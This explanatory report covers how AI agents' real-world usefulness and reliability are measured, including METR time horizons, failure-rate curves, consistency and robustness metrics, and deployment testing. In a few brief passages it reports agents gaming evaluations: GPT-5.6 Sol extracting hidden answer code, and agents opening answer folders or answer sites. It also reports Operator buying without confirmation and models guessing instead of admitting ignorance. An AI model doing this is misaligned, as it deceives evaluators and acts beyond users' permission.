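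Studies of finished work avoid the problem of recruiting participants. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, and had AI models estimate how long each would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, one person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by this estimate. Someone had accepted all of this code, unlike most benchmark patches. But the hours are model estimates, and engineers may now make changes that nobody would have paid for when each took a day by hand.

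### Gains in ordinary workplaces

Earlier studies of other workers found clear gains with much weaker models. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained about twice that, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The company did not assign access at random, so the design is weaker than a randomised trial, but the sample is far larger than METR's.

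Cui and colleagues (2024) also found gains for programmers when they combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those given an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more.

These results are compatible with METR's slowdown. The developers in METR's study had worked on their projects for years, so an assistant could add little to what they knew, and they had high standards for the code it wrote. A new employee has more to learn from it. The company trials also counted finished changes instead of hours, and developers with an assistant may simply submit more small changes. The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment worked about 25% faster on tasks that suited the model, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get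 the right answer on one that didn't. The average effect of AI at work depends heavily on which people and tasks are studied.

### How well the scores predicted usefulness

Benchmarks have predicted the direction of change in real work better than its size. While coding scores rose during 2025, METR's estimates of AI's effect on developers' speed moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up. The evidence is only two trials with wide confidence intervals, but the second included some of the same developers and had a bias that would understate any improvement.

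Benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much the models helped, overstating the benefit in some cases and understating it in others. Models that could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified slowed experts down. The customer-support assistant raised output by 15%, although it used a language model older than ChatGPT that would surely have failed almost every task in GDPval. A support agent can judge a suggested reply in seconds and ignore a bad one, so the tool was useful even at a success rate far too low for a seven-hour report. Benchmarks that count only complete, unaided success don't measure this kind of help.

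A single model's scores also vary widely across benchmarks. Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 88.3% on Mercor's run of GDPval, 54.6% on FrontierCode and 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and someone could present any of these as the share of real work it can do. The two lowest scores come from the benchmarks that measure whether a client or maintainer would accept the work. Their tasks also differ in other ways, but a firm has to decide whether work is acceptable before paying for it.

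Even within one profession, which model ranks first can depend on the test. Gemini 4 Argon led Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks, with a score of 27.4%. It scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is corporate law, but did not lead that benchmark, which Mercor also runs. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but came third on APEX-Agents. Large differences between old and new models tend to appear on every benchmark, but a firm choosing among the current leaders needs results from work like its own.

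The field studies described here all began in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index brought a matching gain in usefulness. Epoch AI's count of merged code comes closer to showing this, but it ends in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2.

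## What do time horizons reveal about reliability?

METR estimates how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer and summarises the result as a time horizon, whereas most benchmarks give one success rate for a mixed set of tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The agent itself usually takes much less time, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended.

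An agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily check its work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but none for higher success rates, where estimates depend heavily on the method.

### From human hours to a success curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

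Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

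p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 46 minutes.

### The values so far

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's figures for GPT-5, given in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), fit that range.

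| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours | Just over 1 hour | About 10 |

The wider ratio for Opus 4.6 may not be real. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. Together, these changes would bring the ratio back to about 4. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

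The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If 80% horizons are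 still four to ten times shorter than 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

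Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. A customer would probably count them as failures, since the model had not done the work.

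### Why there is no 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon takes far more tasks than METR has. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99^300), so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just show that an agent is at least 99% reliable. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. METR's January suite had 228 tasks in total, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

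The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take.

In METR's curve, results on easy tasks also affect the estimates for hard ones. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all those failures as successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures to fit, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Because a few odd failures can change the curve this much, it is a poor guide to success rates near 100%.

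METR responds to concerns about the choice of threshold by arguing that it hardly affects the trend. In the 2025 paper, 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. METR therefore expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. On that view, a firm that needs 80% reliability will get it after two or three more doublings.

This is reasonable evidence about the 80% horizon but weaker evidence about the 99% horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements, as Kwa acknowledges. METR did find that giving every model the same slope best predicted results on unseen tasks, and with a common slope all horizons grow at the same rate. But a curve fitted mostly to ordinary failures can't show how quickly rare ones disappear. If an agent fails at random on 1.5% of tasks, whatever their length, it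 has no 99% horizon until that rate falls, however fast its 50% horizon grows.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet made a fatal mistake is equally likely to make one in each minute the task would take a human. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the length of its 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Failures compound over minutes as they do over steps, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

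Ord's one-parameter curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. It predicted that an 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as a 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, within the margin of error.

The two curves differ much more at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, or 600 minutes, a constant hazard gives

600 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 600 × 0.0145 ≈ 9 minutes

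METR's type of curve, called log-logistic, gives the following with a slope of 0.8:

600 × (1/0.99 − 1)^(1/0.8) = 600 × 0.0101^1.25 ≈ 2 minutes

A slope of 0.8 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon. But the answer is very sensitive to the slope: a slope of 1 gives 6 minutes, and a slope of 0.6, which matches the ratio of 10 between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, gives 17 seconds.

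Ord also estimated the lag between AI agents reaching 50% and 99% reliability on tasks of a given length. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of just over six doublings. The lag would be about four years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and under two years at 3.6 months per doubling. With the log-logistic curve and a slope of 0.8, the 99% horizon is over 300 times shorter, and the lag at the faster rate would be about two and a half years.

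### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the hazard being constant, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents do better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies, and worse on short ones.

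The table applies all three curves to the agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1 hour 46 minutes | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same time horizon at 80% reliability, but at 99% one gives a horizon almost four times as long as the other. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord cites a factor of 20 and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The log-logistic curve fitted that data slightly better.

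The Weibull result also doesn't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that, at every length, an agent never fails on half the tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour it works on the others. It succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. If these were treated as one kind of task, the calculated risk would be 25% in the first hour, 17% in the second and 10% in the third, even though the risk is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

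Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. In a broader model where tasks differ in difficulty, a curve with a slope of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Better data on single attempts would not distinguish these three cases, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

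### What repeated runs add

Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help us tell whether the hazard stays constant, rises or falls during a task. If it is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on equally tricky two-hour tasks, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the hazard rises, both attempts succeed more often than that, because two first hours are safer than a first hour followed by a second. If it falls, they succeed less often.

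The differences are small. For a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the chance that two attempts at a task as long as the 50% horizon both succeed is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2.

Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. In the older set, the results for all five leading models pointed to rising risk. In the newer set, the results for nine of ten models did too, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Attempts made at the same time may also share a technical fault, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. When Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, the results still pointed to rising risk for all five models in the older set, but for only three of five in the newer one. The evidence weakens Ord's revision more than it shows that risk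 rises.

The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, using 48-step problems whose first 24 steps were identical to a separate 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short problem, but in 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on problems of 48 and 96 steps.

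These were small models on artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But METR records only whether an agent completed the whole task, so its results can't show whether agents fail long tasks because risk builds up during the task or because long tasks are harder from the start. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to split up a long job. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell back to about the level of a short problem. In practice, someone would first have to check that the intermediate value was correct.

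### Tasks differ more than attempts do

A 50% success rate can average over tasks that an agent completes with very different reliability. METR finds that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

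*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and task length alone determined the odds of success.

For a firm, this makes retrying less useful and choosing tasks more useful. Suppose a firm has 90 jobs near an agent's 50% horizon. The agent always completes 30 of them, never completes another 30, and completes the rest half the time. One attempt at each job yields 45 successes on average. If the firm can detect every failure and retries each failed job once, the total rises to about 53, and further retries can't raise it above 60. If the agent instead had a 50% chance on every job, one round of retries would raise the total to about 68. If the firm can identify the 30 jobs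 the agent always completes, it can avoid failures by delegating only those.

A few trials can't show that an agent is highly reliable. "Always" here means every time in a handful of attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row. A firm that needs a 98% success rate has to run many more trials to check for it, on jobs similar enough that the result of one is evidence about the next.

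Task length is also an unreliable guide to choosing tasks for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across METR's full suite, but hardly predicts it among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. A firm that limits an agent to five-minute tasks may therefore gain little reliability over one that allows 20-minute tasks.

The spread in difficulty also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It could describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a task picked at random, and the random figure is lower because it includes hard tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated the average-difficulty horizon at about 110 minutes and the random-task horizon at about 5 minutes for one leading model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method comes close to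 describing a random task, and that one of their own models had given 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. They also suspected that Moss's low figure was partly due to errors in estimated human times. A firm that takes whatever work comes in needs the figure for a random task, which is still unsettled.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR warns against reading a time horizon as the amount of a professional's work that an agent can take over. The human times used to calculate it come from people new to the task, such as freelancers or new employees. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

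The test tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

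Horizons also vary widely between fields. Kwa reported in January 2026 that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. In the November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A work-week horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan research for a week, and weaker evidence that it could manage people for a week.

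Even within software, doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't necessarily double the amount of work it automates. Kwa points out that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will take longer to fix each failure.

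## How can an AI agent's reliability be measured?

METR's repeated runs show that an agent with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and others never. Testing each task once can't reveal this. Researchers have therefore begun to run the same task several times, reword it, interfere with the agent's tools, and ask the agent how confident it is in its work.

### Once in five attempts, or all five

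Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them succeed. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so neither score means much unless k is reported.

Two agents can both succeed on 80% of their attempts but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, regardless of earlier results.

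| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The steady agent is easier to deploy. In a few trials, a firm can find the kinds of task it fails, give those to people, and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent can't safely be left alone with any task, since it may succeed at one five times and fail on the sixth. It is better only where someone can check results with little effort and try again. pass@k therefore suits a programmer whose automatic tests catch bad code, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent issues refunds that nobody reviews.

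Leading models have had low pass^5 scores even on routine work. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka tested 18 models on ordinary business tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and most models outside the leading group scored below 20%. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5.

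### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers there want a system to behave the same way each time (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), give warning when it is likely to fail (predictability), and do limited damage when it does fail (safety). The paper measures these four properties with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

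The main consistency metric compares repeated runs of the same task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The steady agent scores 1.0, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

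An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake. The new formula gives scores that are somewhat too high when there are few runs, because an unreliable agent will get the same result every time on some tasks by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

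Three other metrics measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on the same request the next is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.

For robustness, testers change something that shouldn't affect the result and see how much accuracy falls. To test fault robustness, they make some of the agent's tools time out or return errors:

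fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, the ratio of the new accuracy to the old. The same ratio applies when testers paraphrase the instructions or change the agent's environment by renaming database fields or reformatting dates. Artificial Analysis runs a related test, which checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

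Predictability depends on the agent's own confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the same measure on which Epic's sepsis tool did badly, here the chance that a success received a higher rating than a failure. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

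Here c is the agent's confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the steady agent rates every task at 80%, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but those ratings don't help the firm choose which results to check. If it rates its successes at 100% and its failures at 0%, it scores 1, and the firm can ignore the successes and redo the rest. Since the agent gives its ratings after doing the work, they can help the firm decide what to check but not whether to delegate a task.

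An agent can also break a rule while completing its task. OpenAI's Operator, for example, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The safety metrics record how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the worst breach in each task is, on a scale of 0.25, 0.5 or 1:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and otherwise behaves well has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise most averages. The safety score can also hide disasters, though to a lesser degree, since an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A firm should therefore look at frequency and severity separately.

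### Results for 15 models

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent deals with simulated customers and succeeds if the right changes end up in the airline's database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

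Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and the researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls. They also had to stop agents from cheating. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, GAIA's answers were in a folder the agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The final results come from a version that blocks access to both.

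Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The table gives the range across the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks.

| | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 | Most accurate agent |
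|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.85 means that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 16% and 23% of tasks. Consistency also varies with the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives overall consistency scores of 0.61 on what appears to be GAIA and 0.84 on what appears to be τ-bench. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

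Agents handled faulty tools well and reworded instructions less well, particularly on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead to a completely different web search. But the fault test may have been too easy, because in the published pseudocode the software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of faults would remain after three retries, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls.

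Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But on τ-bench, agents remained severely overconfident, and most agents' confidence predicted failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to distinguish failures from successes. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random ratings, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check.

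The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An AI model judged the violations, so these figures are less certain than the success rates.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy partly depends on how the reliability score is built. Accuracy had room to rise from 17% to 80%, but robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was at least 0.84 for every agent and so could hardly rise. Consistency and discrimination are better evidence for the claim because they had plenty of room to improve but improved little on GAIA.

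As of early December 2026, the newest models Princeton listed were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its study can't show whether the models that made large benchmark gains that autumn are also more consistent.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, tests one part of predictability, whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that this encourages developers to build models that always guess. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a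 wrong answer than a right one.

Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the benchmark also measures the share it answers wrongly rather than declines, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

By late 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they gave wrong answers. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the share answered wrongly at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that page, at 68%, but its score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and its 11% rate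 imply that it got fewer questions right, about 59%, but answered fewer than 5% wrongly. It gave about 13 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about three for Fable 5.1.

How often a model guesses seems to depend on how developers train it as well as on how much it knows. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Those figures come from an older set of questions, so they aren't comparable with the Gemini and Claude results.

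How much guessing is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the benchmark's scoring, a guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. But for the $10 task with a possible $500 mistake, a firm would want an answer only if the model was at least 98% sure. Where failed attempts do little harm, as is often the case in programming, a model that tries even when unsure may be more useful. The benchmark also covers only factual questions, so a model that does well on it may still misjudge whether it has booked the right flight.

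### Objections to a separate measure

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because it can't be assumed to follow from capability. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

The study's results partly support the objection. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, and the least accurate is the least reliable. This is partly because an agent that succeeds almost every time has little room to be inconsistent. If the erratic agent's chance of success on each task rose from 80% to 99%, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 0.96 and its pass^5 from 33% to 95%. Better models will therefore probably be more reliable, but reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy.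 Two agents in the study with accuracies of 79% and 80% had discrimination scores of 0.66 and 0.54, so a firm that relies on confidence ratings to decide what to check would be much better off with the slightly less accurate one.

Varied behaviour can also be an advantage. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not very useful, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. The researchers reply that users can leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose. That is a good answer for metrics that compare an agent's actions between runs. The objection applies less to outcome consistency, because a tool can produce different ideas in each run and still consistently do an acceptable job.

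The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are few, and they used only one scaffold for each. They plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They used 26 τ-bench tasks, so a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points if the agent's result on each task never varies between runs.

The framework also has no metric for how reliability changes as a task gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks of different lengths. In one, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each step. Seven models succeeded every time with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on all its four-step tasks, 87% of its eight-step tasks and 13% of its 16-step tasks. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, its 87%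 success rate at eight steps would imply about 76% at 16.

The models were small or old, and each percentage probably comes from only 15 runs. But chance is very unlikely to explain a drop from 87% to 13%, so a consistency score from short tasks may not predict consistency on long ones. Mittal also found that agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third. Because agents rarely recovered from a mistake, this decline may reflect early errors carrying forward rather than a growing risk of new ones. Shortening the history the agent could see, as developers often do to save money, made the decline steeper.

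Equal weights are also hard to justify for any particular use. A firm that needs an auditable process cares most about consistency, while one that serves the public may care more about how well the agent handles reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues call their choices subjective and advise users to look at the individual metrics.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim that an AI system is reliable needs more than an average. It needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from those conditions. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles comes close to this standard. For most agents, nobody records an equivalent of miles, such as hours of work or number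 of tool calls, so reports of failures can't be turned into rates.

Rabanser and colleagues concede that their metrics don't meet the traditional definition of reliability. They argue that this definition can't yet apply to agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and an agent may receive almost any request. They see their metrics as a first step that allows agents to be compared in the meantime.

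The engineering approach would also change how testers score individual runs. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, since the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. They count a run as a success if the agent recognises that it lacks the information it needs and asks a person for help. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would usually pass the first run and fail the second.

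They also warn against calculating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If an agent and a second agent that checks its work each fail on 10% of tasks, both would fail on only 1% of tasks if their failures were independent. But agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If they always did, the checker would catch nothing and the system's failure rate would stay at 10%.

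## How should an evaluation for deployment be designed?

An agent and its checker can fail together, so a firm has to test the whole system it plans to use, on its own work and with its own staff as checkers. Suppose a clothing retailer wants an agent to handle its 20,000 refund requests a month. It would shortlist models from published scores, test one on past requests, work out at which error rates the agent would be profitable, try it on a small share of live requests, and keep measuring after release. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, likewise builds the tests around an organisation's own goals.

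### Reweighting published scores

Many benchmarks weight every category of task equally, but a firm rarely handles equal amounts of each. The table gives invented scores for two models on four kinds of refund request, and each kind's share of the requests at the retailer and at a travel agency.

| Kind of request | Model A correct | Model B correct | Share at the retailer | Share at the travel agency |
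|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund within the rules | 99% | 94% | 72% | 20% |
| Faulty goods or service | 95% | 93% | 18% | 15% |
| Partial refund | 88% | 91% | 8% | 40% |
| Exception to the rules | 78% | 90% | 2% | 25% |

With equal weights, Model B scores 92% and Model A scores 90%. Each firm finds the rate it can expect by multiplying the score in each row by that row's share of its requests and adding the results. For Model A at the retailer, that is 0.72 × 99 + 0.18 × 95 + 0.08 × 88 + 0.02 × 78, or 97.0%.

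| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Retailer's weights | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Travel agency's weights | 88.8% | 91.7% |

The retailer should prefer the model with the lower benchmark score, which would make fewer than half as many mistakes on its requests.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states the general rule: a system does worse in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones it handles worst. If e is the error rate in a category, w the firm's share of such tasks and b the benchmark's share, then

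deployment error − benchmark error = sum over categories of (w − b) × e

For Model A, the difference is −7 percentage points at the retailer and about +1 at the travel agency, where partial refunds and exceptions make up 65% of requests. Replacing each error rate with the average cost of errors in that category gives the difference in money.

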